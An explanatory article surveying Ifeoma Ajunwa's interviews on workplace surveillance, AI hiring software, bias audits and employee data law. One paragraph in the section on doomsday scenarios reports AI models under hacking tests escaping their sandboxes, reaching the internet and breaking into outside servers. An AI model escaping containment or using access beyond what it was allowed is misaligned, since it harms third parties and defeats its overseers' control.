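# Ifeoma Ajunwa's interviews and podcast appearances on AI at work

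## Ajunwa's public appearances and her account of the quantified worker

Ifeoma Ajunwa is a lawyer and sociologist who studies what happens to workers when employers delegate hiring, monitoring and evaluation to software. She is the Asa Griggs Candler Professor of Law at Emory University and the founding director of its AI and Future of Work Program. She is also a faculty associate of the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for the study of the internet and society. According to the center, she has testified before the US Congress, advised federal agencies and consulted for Fortune 500 technology companies. Her first book, *The Quantified Worker* (2023), takes its title from what she calls worker quantification, an idea she has been explaining in public since 2017. The idea is that employers now reduce workers themselves, not only their tasks, to data points.

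Ajunwa's doctorate in sociology at Columbia University was an ethnography of an organisation that helps people leaving prison, according to the biography for *The Quantified Worker* (2017), her first talk at the Berkman Klein Center. Her interviews with the job seekers there first led her to hiring software. She taught at Cornell and the University of North Carolina before moving to Emory in July 2023. In 2017 she expected to publish the book the following year. It took until 2023, and she spent part of that time abroad on a Fulbright, as she told Justin Hendrix in *Ifeoma Ajunwa on the Quantified Worker* (2023), an interview for the nonprofit outlet Tech Policy Press.

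Ajunwa wants a wide audience. In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Ifeoma Ajunwa on the limitless boundaries of employee surveillance*, she hoped that employees and lawmakers would read her book, as well as business leaders and HR departments. Hanselman (2023) hosted her on a technology podcast in *The Quantified Worker with Dr. Ifeoma Ajunwa*. *Are You Being Surveilled at Work?* (2023), from the American Constitution Society, a network of progressive lawyers, discusses whether workers can refuse surveillance and keep their jobs. Steve Inskeep interviewed her for national radio in NPR's *U.S. employers are using AI to essentially reduce workers to numbers*. She stresses different points to different audiences. She warned the business school that extra data about employees can expose a company to lawsuits, and told NPR's listeners about a supervisor who used a work app to track a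 woman through her weekend.

Her topics have also changed. In her 2017 talk, she asked whether privacy is just another good that people may trade for a job. By 2019 hosts often asked about hiring software, though Michael Kwet's Tech Empire podcast also covered Fitbits and smartphone spying, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Quantified Worker and Worker Surveillance*. The Good Code podcast placed hiring algorithms in a long history of employers measuring time and output, according to Metacast's *Ifeoma Ajunwa on Quantifying Workers* (2019). Her book then led to several conversations, including a Harvard event with the legal scholar Yochai Benkler (the Berkman Klein Center's *The Quantified Worker*) and a long podcast interview with Ethan Zuckerman (Reimagining the Internet's *What's the answer when workplace surveillance creeps into the home?*). The Zuckerman episode is undated,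 but he introduces her as an Emory professor, which places it after July 2023. LSE's *AI and the workplace with Professor Ifeoma Ajunwa* (2025) still focused on the workplace, while Boles (2026), in *Where better than universities?*, asked her about governing AI in general.

| Date | Host | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2017 | Berkman Klein Center, lunchtime talk | Worker privacy and dignity under new technology |
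| 8 April 2019 | NPR | Whether AI can remove human bias from hiring |
| 9 April 2019 | Michael Kwet, Tech Empire | Hiring software, wearables, phone surveillance |
| 28 May 2019 | Good Code | Quantification then and now; hiring algorithms |
| 8 July 2019 | Present Value | Law and technology at each stage of a job |
| 30 October 2019 | WBUR | AI in hiring |
| 8 February 2021 | Colleen Ammerman and David Homa, Harvard Business School | Surveillance, remote work, hiring tools, wearables |
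| 26 January 2023 | Scott Hanselman, Hanselminutes | Employers' use of data; privacy and autonomy |
| 23 July 2023 | Justin Hendrix, Tech Policy Press | The book, from Taylorism to regulation |
| 25 July 2023 | Jeanne Hruska, ACS | Automated hiring and workplace surveillance |
| 30 August 2023 | Steve Inskeep, NPR | AI that hires and monitors workers |
| 13 November 2023 | Berkman Klein Center, with Yochai Benkler; Sharon Block moderating | The book |
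| Undated, after July 2023 | Ethan Zuckerman, Reimagining the Internet | History of workplace surveillance; workers' rights |
| 8 March 2025 | SXSW panel, with Julie Owono | Marginalised communities and global AI governance |
| August 2025 | LSE, The Ballpark | AI in recruitment and in managing staff |
| 30 October 2026 | Sy Boles, Harvard Gazette | AI law, accountability, universities |

### From the stopwatch to the tracking app

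Ajunwa starts the history with Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer behind scientific management, or Taylorism. (The Tech Policy Press transcript mistakenly has "Francis Winslow Taylor" at the start of the 19th century. Taylor lived from 1856 to 1915 and published *The Principles of Scientific Management* in 1911, so she means the start of the 20th.) Taylor sent managers onto the factory floor to watch a job, break it into small steps, time them and settle on one best way, which they could teach to any worker. He also wanted to stop "soldiering", workers' habit of looking busy while doing as little as possible. But as she told Zuckerman, he focused on the job, and with a clipboard and pen he couldn't monitor workers once they went home.

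According to Ajunwa, Henry Ford paid detectives in his Sociological Department to go into workers' homes to see what they ate and whether they drank, and to follow them on their days off to catch them gambling. She says Ford wanted so much to produce an ideal American that shareholders sued him for caring more about social engineering than about profit.

The department was real, and part of a worker's pay depended on satisfying its investigators. Ajunwa's account of the lawsuit is less accurate. The famous shareholder case is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. The Dodge brothers sued because Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and was putting the profits into expansion and cheaper cars, not because of the home visits. Ford's talk of spreading the benefits of industry did come up, so she has the theme right.

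Software then removes the practical limits that held Taylor and Ford back. An employer no longer needs a person to follow workers, because a phone with a productivity app can track them continuously, at work and at home. The examples of tracked data that Ajunwa gave Hendrix and NPR include keystrokes per minute, emails per day, conversations with co-workers, location and sleep. She objects that a manager who has all these numbers and little else starts to see "a set of numbers" in place of a person, and judges the worker by them.

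*The Quantified Worker* opens with a day in the life of a quantified worker, which Ajunwa insists is "not the future". A wristband wakes the worker and reports how she slept to a wellness programme, and in return her employer pays her health insurance premium. A door code records how long she spends in the bathroom. One program takes screenshots of her computer, and another tracks her visits to LinkedIn for signs that she is about to leave. The passage overstates how closely an ordinary worker was monitored in 2023. The woman is a composite of office and factory workers, and Ajunwa hedges several details with "might", including the chip under her skin. The passage works better as a list of what an employer can do, which is still alarming.

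Ajunwa concedes in the same passage that quantification is as old as the valuation of Roman slaves and the counting of cotton that enslaved Africans picked in the Americas. This complicates her story a little, because a slave's price is a number attached to a person, so the move from measuring tasks to measuring people didn't simply begin with Taylor and continue to the present. Taylor also gave some attention to the person, since his 1911 book told managers to select workers scientifically. Her claim about degree still holds: nobody before could collect this much information about so many workers, all day long, and let a machine act on it.

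### Why she blames ideology as well as technology

Ajunwa accepts much of the obvious explanation for all this tracking, which is that it became cheap. She compares surveillance software to Chekhov's gun, which someone has to fire once the audience has seen it on stage. Managers hear that a tool exists, worry about falling behind their competitors and buy it, often without asking whether it will raise productivity. She also told Zuckerman that employers and workers no longer trust each other to do their best, and that measurement now takes the place of that trust.

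The tools are cheap, but Ajunwa told Hendrix that companies could have kept them inside the workplace. She attributes their wider use to a belief that work should have no boundaries, that it can follow people home and on holiday, and that work-life balance is a myth. She adds that American law has done little to prevent this, with almost no federal limits on workplace surveillance. In Europe, by contrast, unions are more common and people more readily accept that workers should have a say in how an employer runs the workplace.

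With Zuckerman she went further back, to neoliberalism and an American individualism that plays down the state's duty of care. "Ideology" becomes a broad label here, and the most convincing part of the explanation is a financial incentive. American employers pay for their workers' health care, so they have a reason to care what those workers eat and how they sleep. This could be tested, since employers should show less interest in health data where the state pays the medical bills. Ajunwa doesn't make that comparison in these interviews, and the argument remains plausible but untested. She does bring up France's universal health care with Hendrix, but only to illustrate the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should judge what is fair as if they didn't know their own place in society.

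It still matters a good deal, because if the technology alone determined how far employers went, lawyers could do little about it.

### "AI realist"

Hendrix ended by asking which way she thought things would go. Ajunwa replied that people in AI ethics sort one another into optimists and pessimists, but that she is an "AI realist", meaning she thinks AI is here to stay, at work and elsewhere, and that whether its role will be bad is not predetermined. She thought in 2023 that the United States was heading for disaster because it had no regulations, but that it could change course if it found the political will. "No regulations" was an exaggeration, since earlier in the conversation she had discussed an Illinois law on biometric data and a New York City law on hiring software that had just taken effect.

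She had held this position earlier at Harvard Business School, where she joked that people take scholars like her for Cassandras and placed herself somewhere between the pessimists and the "blind-eyed" optimists. She said then that technological tools are just tools and that the results depend on how people use them. This doesn't fit well with her argument about ideology, because a tool that comes with a belief about boundless work isn't quite neutral. She seems to have noticed this, because in the later Tech Policy Press interview she said that people can use technology for good or ill, then immediately added that an ideology may come with it and influence how they use it.

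Her realism also has a limit. When Zuckerman asked whether there could be a good version of the quantified future, some "positive Taylorism", Ajunwa rejected the term but accepted the use of data. She considers quantification "inherently negative" because it reduces human beings to numbers. A "data-enabled" workplace, however, could use the same technology to help people do their jobs, and could accept that some of them will fall ill. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes quantification harmful by definition, which leaves the question of which uses of the technology are harmful. Zuckerman suggested drawing the line at the factory gate, between timing people's work and investigating their lives outside it. But much of what worries Ajunwa, including keystroke counting, is measurement of the work itself.

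### Present harms and doomsday scenarios

When Inskeep interviewed her in August 2023, ChatGPT was less than a year old and newspapers were running frequent warnings about human extinction. Ajunwa told NPR that "the conversation has been hijacked a bit by AI doomsday scenarios", set in a distant future when AI becomes sentient, while employers were already using AI on their workers. Many others said similar things that year. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk disputes a *Nature* editorial that made the same complaint, and asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

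Part of her complaint is an empirical claim about attention, which researchers have since tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. They worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Reading about catastrophe increased their worry about it without reducing their worry about immediate harms.

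That is good evidence against the idea that doomsday headlines crowd out readers' other worries, but much weaker evidence about editors, funders and legislators, who have limited time and money to allocate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, leaves that institutional question open and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential governance agendas can push documented harms out of view. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is more confident that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. So "hijacked" seems wrong as a description of the public's attention, and it remains unproven for institutions.

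The best reply to Ajunwa comes from people who share her concerns and have another one. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of the most prominent scientists to warn of catastrophe, counts discrimination among the harms AI is already doing in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published two months before her NPR interview. He told TIME that the two causes help each other. The EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI both covered the whole range of risks, he pointed out, and anyone who fears the worst must also defend human rights, because a dictator surrounded by flatterers would handle an existential risk badly: "if we lose democracy, we're cooked". (President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, which takes away half of the legislative evidence but leaves the argument about dictators alone.)

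Bengio's case doesn't need AI to become sentient, either. It starts from the view of many experts that superhuman abilities could arrive within a few years, though it might take decades. A system that can plan, write code and get into other people's computers can do damage whether or not it feels anything. Pazzanese (2026) reported in *When AI goes rogue* that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such cases in July 2026. Models being tested for their hacking skills had escaped their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, reached the internet and broken into outside companies' servers. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist whom Pazzanese interviewed, recalled that only a year earlier people had told researchers like him that they were guarding against science fiction.

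Ajunwa's language had changed by October 2026, when she told Boles that liability remained a valid concern, "especially now that we have AI agents that can run amok". The Gazette linked those words to Pazzanese's article. She treats agents much as she treats hiring software, as a legal problem in which someone has to answer for what the system does. She would rather have rules in place before the harm than a lawsuit after it. The "far off horizon" in her 2023 remarks dated quickly, but her point about neglected workers doesn't depend on how distant the other dangers are.

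## How AI hiring tools screen people out

The former prisoners whom Ajunwa interviewed for her doctorate kept telling her, "I hate computers." She told Zuckerman on Reimagining the Internet that she first put this down to inexperience, since people who went to prison in the 1990s had missed the arrival of the internet. When she asked more questions, they said they would ask for an application at a local shop or fast food restaurant, and the manager would tell them to apply online. They would then go to a library, get help with the form, send it off and hear nothing.

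Re-entry programmes were teaching former prisoners to control their anger and do well in interviews, but employers weren't inviting them to any. Ajunwa learned that employers had set up hiring software to look for gaps in employment, which a long prison sentence leaves, and to reject anyone who ticked a box for a criminal conviction. In some cases an arrest was enough. She had expected online applications to open up access to work, but came to see them as a way to cull people who looked unfit for any job.

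This kind of screening doesn't require AI. Employers choose to screen applicants with a conviction box, and a manager reading paper forms could apply that rule just as harshly. But applicants could try to persuade a manager, and the software took away that chance. The job seekers could report that they heard nothing back, but not which settings were responsible, so their story is better at explaining where Ajunwa's question came from than at showing how common such filters were.

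### From keyword filter to AI grade

According to Ajunwa, an application usually goes through a keyword filter first. She told Hendrix that these résumé parsers are rudimentary and simply pick out the résumés that contain certain words. Hiring systems then generally sort applications into green, yellow and red, like a traffic light, a description she takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. A person will read the green applications and may read the yellow ones. Ajunwa says the red ones disappear without a record.

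Candidates who get through may next face an automated video interview. They sit alone in front of a camera, read questions off the screen and answer within a time limit. Looking into the lens counts as eye contact. An AI often grades the recording, which surprised many of the candidates Ajunwa spoke to, because they had assumed a human would watch it.

The three-way sorting does happen. O'Neil's consultancy, ORCAA, audited HireVue, a leading seller of automated video interviews. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers a case in which the top-ranked candidates get an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked are rejected and a human reviewer looks at the rest. ORCAA adds that this case isn't necessarily typical of HireVue's business.

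### How past hiring becomes a rule

Ajunwa and her co-author Daniel Greene read 135 archival texts about hiring platforms from 1990 to 2006. She told Zuckerman that the original tagline was "clone your best worker". *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (Ajunwa, 2020) gives the wording as "clone your best people" and traces it to the instruction manuals of Unicru, an early maker of hiring software. The manuals encouraged clients to look for people like their employees with high sales, so if those employees were mostly men, the people selected were mostly men too.

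Ajunwa told Zuckerman that vendors began only later to sell the software as a cure for bias. Her own article suggests more overlap, because it quotes a 2001 *Chicago Tribune* piece that already recommends AI for diversity on the grounds that it is blind to colour, age and sexual orientation.

Today the cloning happens through training data. A model learns which features were associated with success among past applicants, then scores new applicants by those features. Ajunwa told NPR that if a company has historically excluded women or minorities, they will be missing from the data and the system will repeat the pattern. It can do this without data on anyone's sex or race. Zuckerman recalled an example from Ajunwa's book in which a system came to favour lacrosse players, who in America tend to be privileged white men.

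Ajunwa told the Harvard Business School AI Institute that the choice between human and machine judgment is a "false binary", because people write the initial program and choose the data. When other scholars propose handing hiring to machines because nobody can debug a human being, she asks who is creating the machine. She had made the same point on WBUR radio in 2019, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Your AI Interviewer Will See You Now*. In her 2020 article, she puts much of the blame on American law, which lets employers hire for something as vague as "cultural fit".

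The argument refutes the idea that software is neutral by nature, but it doesn't show that a tool will judge people the way its makers would.

When Inskeep asked how a computer becomes racist, Ajunwa said the word for it was "automation bias", and explained that people tend to see automated processes as less prone to bias. Her explanation is close to how researchers normally use the term, for a human habit of relying too heavily on a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. But Inskeep had asked about prejudice in the machine's results, which is usually called algorithmic bias. In hiring, each makes the other worse, since a recruiter who trusts the ranking has no reason to look at the applicants in the red pile.

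### Amazon and HireVue

Ajunwa told the Harvard Business School hosts that Amazon had built a hiring program to find more women for computer science and engineering jobs, but that it turned out to be biased against them. She is right about the bias, which Dastin (2018) first reported for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. But his sources said that Amazon wanted to mechanise the search for top talent. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from ten years of past résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as well as graduates of two women's colleges, and it favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

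Nothing in Dastin's report suggests that Amazon set out to recruit women. Ajunwa may have been thinking of its closing lines, which mention a newer team that was trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity. In the introduction to her 2020 article, she tells the Amazon story without saying that the company was trying to recruit women. Her spoken version is more ironic, but the accurate one better illustrates her point about training data, because the tool could mark women down without anyone thinking about them. The example is also less clear-cut than it looks, because the tool recommended unqualified people almost at random, which was one reason the project ended. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it didn't dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

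Her account of HireVue is less accurate. She told Hendrix that the company's audit had found problems, mainly with a wide range of accents. ORCAA's audit reported no such finding. It concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and listed accents as a subject still under study. HireVue had compared native with non-native speakers, but the report doesn't give the results, and the company had not yet looked at regional accents. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) likewise treated accents as something the company should investigate.

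ORCAA documented a problem with short answers. HireVue was sending about 5% of videos to human scorers because they contained too little to grade, and minority candidates gave a disproportionate share of very short replies such as "I don't know". The company responded by letting the algorithm score those replies. This evened out who got a human reviewer, but it doesn't show whether the scores were fair.

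The favorable findings also deserve somewhat less weight, because ORCAA examined only one use of the software and took HireVue's word that it had made the fixes. Still, the report contradicts Ajunwa's claim to Zuckerman that existing hiring systems do not check for bias. HireVue was already testing its scores by sex, age, race and ethnicity before the audit.

Her account of facial analysis is better supported. HireVue did score facial movements, and she told Hendrix that it claims to have stopped. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* dates the change to March 2020, ten months before the company announced it. In *Industry leadership*, Zuloaga (2021) wrote that HireVue made the change because visual data added little predictive power once language analysis had improved. In December 2020, HireVue was still removing visual features from older models as each came up for its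 annual review.

### Why the red pile matters

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the software advances 300 of the men and 120 of the women. The women's selection rate is 30% and the men's is 50%, a ratio of 0.6. Under the US four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. Chance is a poor explanation here, because the gap is about six standard errors. An auditor would next have to check whether the men were better qualified.

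If the employer deletes the 580 rejected applications, it still has 300 files from men and 120 from women. Those files could also have come from a pool of 750 men and 250 women, in which case 40% of the men and 48% of the women advanced. Without the rejected applications, or at least a count of applicants by sex, nobody can compute either rate. To find out which filter turned the women away, an auditor needs the applications themselves. Ajunwa therefore wants hiring systems to keep rejected applications and to have auditing built in.

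### Accents, disability and faces

Ajunwa told NPR about a man who spoke fluent English as a second language and felt that an AI interviewer had marked him down for his diction. She also told Hendrix about a system that rated Southerners as unsure of themselves because their sentences seemed to end like questions. These are anecdotes, and experiments on general-purpose AI models have had mixed results. *VIBE* (2026) measures how much a speaker's accent changes speech models' answers. In a check with 24 speakers, the effect was smallest when the models reviewed job candidates (1.97 on the benchmark's scale) and largest when they gave advice (8.25). *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports that accent had no significant overall effect on how helpful models' replies were, based on 2,880 scores. But when an AI judge had to choose between replies to speakers with two different accents, it picked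 the replies to Eastern European speakers only 31.6% of the time.

A system that grades a transcript does not process the speaker's accent, but traces of it can remain in the grammar. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested this by leaving out articles such as "the", as many learners of English do, and having language models rate the answers for hiring. About half the models showed no significant bias, while Llama-3.3-70B, one of the larger ones, showed the strongest. Every model penalised hedging. These experiments make an accent penalty plausible in some commercial interview products, but none of them tested such a product, so an employer would have to test its own to know.

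The evidence on disability is more about people's experiences than their scores. *Surveilling Suitability* (Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, draws on focus groups and interviews with 19 people with disabilities. Participants expected AI to mark them down for poor eye contact, an unusual tone of voice or unclear speech, much as Ajunwa had warned Hendrix that autistic candidates and people who can't sit still might lose out. Some described hiding their disability to get through. One participant, who has brain fog, said that being able to ask an interviewer for clarification was really important. A few liked being able to record their answers at home, at a convenient time.

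Only nine of the 19 participants had ever taken an AI interview. The researchers also showed participants a HireVue marketing video and told them that such software analyses facial expressions, though HireVue says it had dropped that feature years earlier. That weakens the findings about faces, but having nobody to ask is a problem whatever the software measures. It is still hard to say whether disabled candidates get lower scores. ORCAA noted that employers often don't collect data on disability, which the selection-rate test requires.

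Ajunwa overstates how much emotional expression differs between cultures. She told Hendrix that no expression of emotion is universal, and that a Russian might find a broadly smiling American suspicious. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* and concluded that people produce largely the same expressions everywhere, with cultural nuances. Her point about smiles has some support. According to *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, a broad smile suggests competence in Western societies but may suggest naivety or incompetence in Eastern ones. Cultures seem to differ less in how they perceive confidence. *Dynamic facial movements shape how confident speakers appear* reports that Western European and East Asian participants mostly associated the same movements with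 it.

A better objection to grading faces is that a face is a poor guide to what anyone is feeling, whatever their culture. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) showed video clips to Korean adults and compared software readings of 148 faces with what the people said they felt. The correlation was 0.43 for joy and 0.28 for anxiety, and it wasn't significant for sadness. The researchers had already excluded seven people with implausibly high readings, whom an employer's software might have graded. When they checked such cases by hand, they found that the software could read makeup or eyebrow shape as sadness, and naturally large eyes as fear.

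Face-reading software also performed poorly in other tests. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), it matched users' own reports 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) describes software that labelled 15 of 24 people as neutral throughout the most critical part of the test. Neither test involved a job interview, but job candidates have more reason than most people to control their faces.

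### When AI does the interviewing or the grading

Two large field experiments are more favourable to AI. In one, Jabarian and Henkel (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2026, first published in 2025) randomly assigned applicants to a live interview with either an AI voice agent or a human recruiter. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025), and the main comparison covered 53,660 applications (*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, 2026). Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. The 2025 abstract also reports 18% more job starts and 17% higher retention after 30 days (reproduced in Marginal Revolution, *AI-led job interviews*, 2025).

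Jabarian and Henkel link the gains to consistency, since the AI's interviews were more structured and drew out more information relevant to hiring. Given the choice, nearly four in five applicants picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, although about 7% of its interviews had technical glitches. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made the hiring decisions, so the experiment is good evidence for using AI to interview applicants but doesn't address Ajunwa's main objection, which is to AI judging them.

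For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three kinds of tech job in the United States, drew 3,296 applicants, and had a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters score the same 1,019 interviews. The AI scored women and under-represented minorities about 0.2 standard deviations higher than the recruiters did, and the share of women on its shortlists was over 10 percentage points higher. Its scores were also generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting applicants' success in the labour market a year later.

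This finding is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Ajunwa's argument about training data, because the tool learned from more than 125,000 interviews rated by human experts, yet it rated women more favorably than the human raters did. One possible reason is that it used only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the candidates. If so, the result supports her objection to grading faces and voices. The gap alone doesn't show whether the AI or the recruiters judged women correctly, and the career data came from LinkedIn profiles, which show who found work but not how well they did it.

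The recorded interview screened people out before anyone graded it. Avery and colleagues found that only 40% of applicants invited to a recorded interview completed it, compared with 68% of a small group invited to a live Zoom interview and 85% of a control group who only had to click a link to confirm their interest. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to finish the recorded interview. Telling applicants that an AI would grade them made no significant difference. In a separate survey experiment, people rated recorded interviews as less fair than live ones and expected more competition. An employer that computed selection rates only from finished interviews would miss the women who dropped out, so an audit has to count everyone who applied.

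Ajunwa conceded to the Harvard Business School hosts that automated hiring could make bias easier to see than it is in traditional hiring. If employers had to retain the data, she said, it could show exactly who applies and who gets the job. "The worst black box is the human mind", she added, quoting a saying in her field. In her 2020 article, she notes the same irony in the Amazon case, where the tool exposed the disparity in concrete numbers.

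## How employers monitor workers and what happens to the data

Applicants who get past hiring software may find software supervising them on the job too. Ajunwa calls this a "mechanical manager", a term she told NPR she uses for AI that does work people used to think only a human could do. Much of its information comes from bossware, a half-joking name for programs that let a boss watch workers remotely. *Limitless Worker Surveillance* (Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz, 2017) gives the freelancing site Upwork as an example. Upwork's software took screenshots six times an hour, recorded keystrokes and mouse clicks, and could add webcam photos. Clients could log in at any time to check that their freelancer was working.

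The software then compares such counts with a target. BetterWorks showed each worker's progress as a tree on a dashboard visible to the whole company. The tree shrivelled if the worker fell behind, so the penalty was embarrassment. Ajunwa told Hendrix that Amazon workers had received text messages saying they had missed their quota and no longer had a job. She offered this as something "we've heard", and a text message alone doesn't show whether a human approved the decision.

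Her most detailed example of how recordings could be used to score and then penalise workers concerns doctors. Many now use AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write the notes. Cohen, Ajunwa and Parikh (2025) warn in their *New England Journal of Medicine* article, *Medical AI and Clinician Surveillance*, that a hospital could use the same recordings to check how often a doctor's advice departs from its guidelines. It could also look for "efficiency outliers", who spend longer talking to patients than the hospital wants. Software could combine such measures into a performance score, and the hospital could adjust the doctor's pay accordingly. The Berkman Klein Center's notice of the article, *Medical AI and Clinician Surveillance* (2025), adds that AI could monitor doctors' online messages for responsiveness, tone and diagnostic reasoning.

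This is a warning about what hospitals could do with scribes, not evidence that they are doing it. But Cohen and colleagues point out that employers have already ended the contracts of physicians who didn't meet expectations for visit times. Doctors adopted the scribes to save themselves paperwork, so a hospital could monitor them without installing anything new.

### At home, with few federal limits

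The pandemic moved much of this monitoring into people's homes. Ajunwa told Hendrix that people with tracking software on their computers are more "living at work" than working from home. She also told him that employers have "carte blanche" under federal law to monitor workers.

She is close to right about company devices. The main federal statute is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which restricts the interception of calls, emails and other messages. *Employee Privacy Rights* (2026) says its broad exceptions let employers monitor communications on systems they own and intercept messages in the ordinary course of business. The Act also makes an exception for consent, which an employer can make a condition of the job. Two other laws ban unauthorised access to stored messages and to computers, but Ajunwa and colleagues explain that an employer generally doesn't need a worker's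 authorisation to look at its own machines. *Employee GPS Tracking* (King, 2016) notes that no federal statute directly regulates how private employers track workers by GPS.

Federal law does limit what information employers may seek. The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical examinations and questions about disability, and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) restricts the collection of genetic information. Ajunwa told Zuckerman that intrusive surveillance can also violate workers' right to organise under federal labour law. Some states go further. Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell workers about electronic monitoring, and California gives workers the right to see and correct the data their employers hold and to opt out of its sale. "Carte blanche" is therefore a fair description of most routine monitoring, but employers are not free to collect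 any information they want.

### The weekend tracker and the DNA test

The woman in Ajunwa's NPR story about weekend tracking is Myrna Arias, a California sales executive who sued the money-transfer company Intermex in 2015. Ajunwa said that Arias's supervisor also harassed her with remarks about her personal life. According to her complaint, as described by Courthouse News, her boss told her and several colleagues to install Xora, an app with GPS tracking. He admitted that the company would monitor them off duty and bragged that he knew how fast she was driving. Arias accepted tracking during working hours but compared off-duty tracking to a prisoner's ankle bracelet. She uninstalled the app, and Intermex fired her a few weeks later.

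The suit did allege weekend monitoring, as HR Dive reported, and Arias's lawyer said the app kept running in the background after she closed it. Ajunwa got those details right but presented one side's allegations as facts. The boast about Arias's driving is the only personal remark of this kind in the reports. Ajunwa left out the firing, which supports her point better than the harassment does. Uninstalling the app was against company policy, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Employer sued for invasion of privacy by tracking its employees every move* (2015), so Arias could refuse the tracking only by risking her job.

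Ajunwa concluded from cases like this that "there is really no regulation" of how employers use such tools. California is a weak example for that claim, because it is one of the few states with a law on location tracking. It is a misdemeanour there to use an electronic device to track someone without their consent. How much this law protects workers depends on whether installing an app on the boss's orders counts as consent.

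Her second case comes from a warehouse in Georgia where somebody kept leaving faeces. The employer, Atlas Logistics, took DNA samples from two workers, who were not responsible. They sued and won about $2.2 million in the first case under the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) to reach trial. Ajunwa told the Harvard Business School AI Institute that both men were African American, and that the judge had noted that singling them out could amount to harassment or discrimination.

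The ruling in *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics* was about whether Atlas had asked its workers for "genetic information." Atlas argued that it hadn't, because its test only compared samples and revealed nothing about anyone's health. Judge Amy Totenberg held in 2015 that the wording of the statute covered the test, and a jury then set the damages. Ajunwa's 2017 article likewise mentions only the genetic claim. She is right that Congress wrote GINA to stop employers and insurers from discriminating on the basis of people's genes, and that these workers used it to punish an intrusive investigation. She also asks why the company didn't put up a camera, which would have been legal.

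Ajunwa doesn't think it is safer for an employer to monitor everyone than to single people out, because the same software can reveal more damaging facts about some workers than about others. Screenshots of everyone's computers may show that a worker who hasn't come out to colleagues is gay, or that another has small children she hasn't mentioned because mothers get passed over for promotion.

She also makes this argument to employers, summing it up as "more data, more problems". If a company fires the gay worker, it can no longer claim that it didn't know his sexual orientation. By the time she gave this example, the Supreme Court had ruled, in 2020, that federal law bans firing people for being gay. The worker would still have to show that the company's knowledge led to the firing. The risk of a lawsuit gives a careful employer a reason to collect less, but it does little to help a worker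 who never finds out what the software picked up.

### Wellness programmes

Ajunwa's third case is Castlight, a company that analyses health data for employers. She told the business school that Castlight asked employees to download an app that tracked their prescriptions. Women stop taking certain medicines when they are pregnant or about to be, so the company could work out who was planning a baby. She attributed the story to *The New York Times*.

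*The Wall Street Journal* first reported in February 2016 that Castlight searched insurance claims for women who had stopped filling birth control prescriptions, and also used fertility-related searches on its own app. According to the *Journal*, employers received totals and not the women's names. Totals protect women's privacy at a company as large as Walmart, which was a Castlight client, but protect it less in an office with only three women of childbearing age.

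Ajunwa added that the Pregnancy Discrimination Act protects women who are pregnant but not those about to become pregnant, who would have no legal recourse. That is wrong. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court struck down a battery maker's ban on fertile women in jobs that exposed them to lead, and held that the Act covers discrimination based on the potential for pregnancy. Such discrimination is hard to prove in practice, since a woman who doesn't know about the prediction has no reason to suspect that it was why she wasn't promoted.

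Castlight had this business because American employers pay for so much health care. Ajunwa told Reimagining the Internet that wellness programmes arose for the same reason. She and her colleagues cite figures showing that 99% of large firms offered at least one wellness programme in 2013. By 2015, employers that used financial incentives were spending an average of $693 per employee on them, up from $430 five years earlier.

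The incentives can include penalties. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law accused the manufacturer Flambeau of cancelling a man's health insurance because he hadn't completed its medical tests and health questionnaire, but Flambeau won in court. Employers' medical bills only partly explain these programmes, because the government also helped create them. It has promoted workplace wellness since the 1970s, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 let employers tie up to 30% of the cost of coverage to health targets such as a worker's weight.

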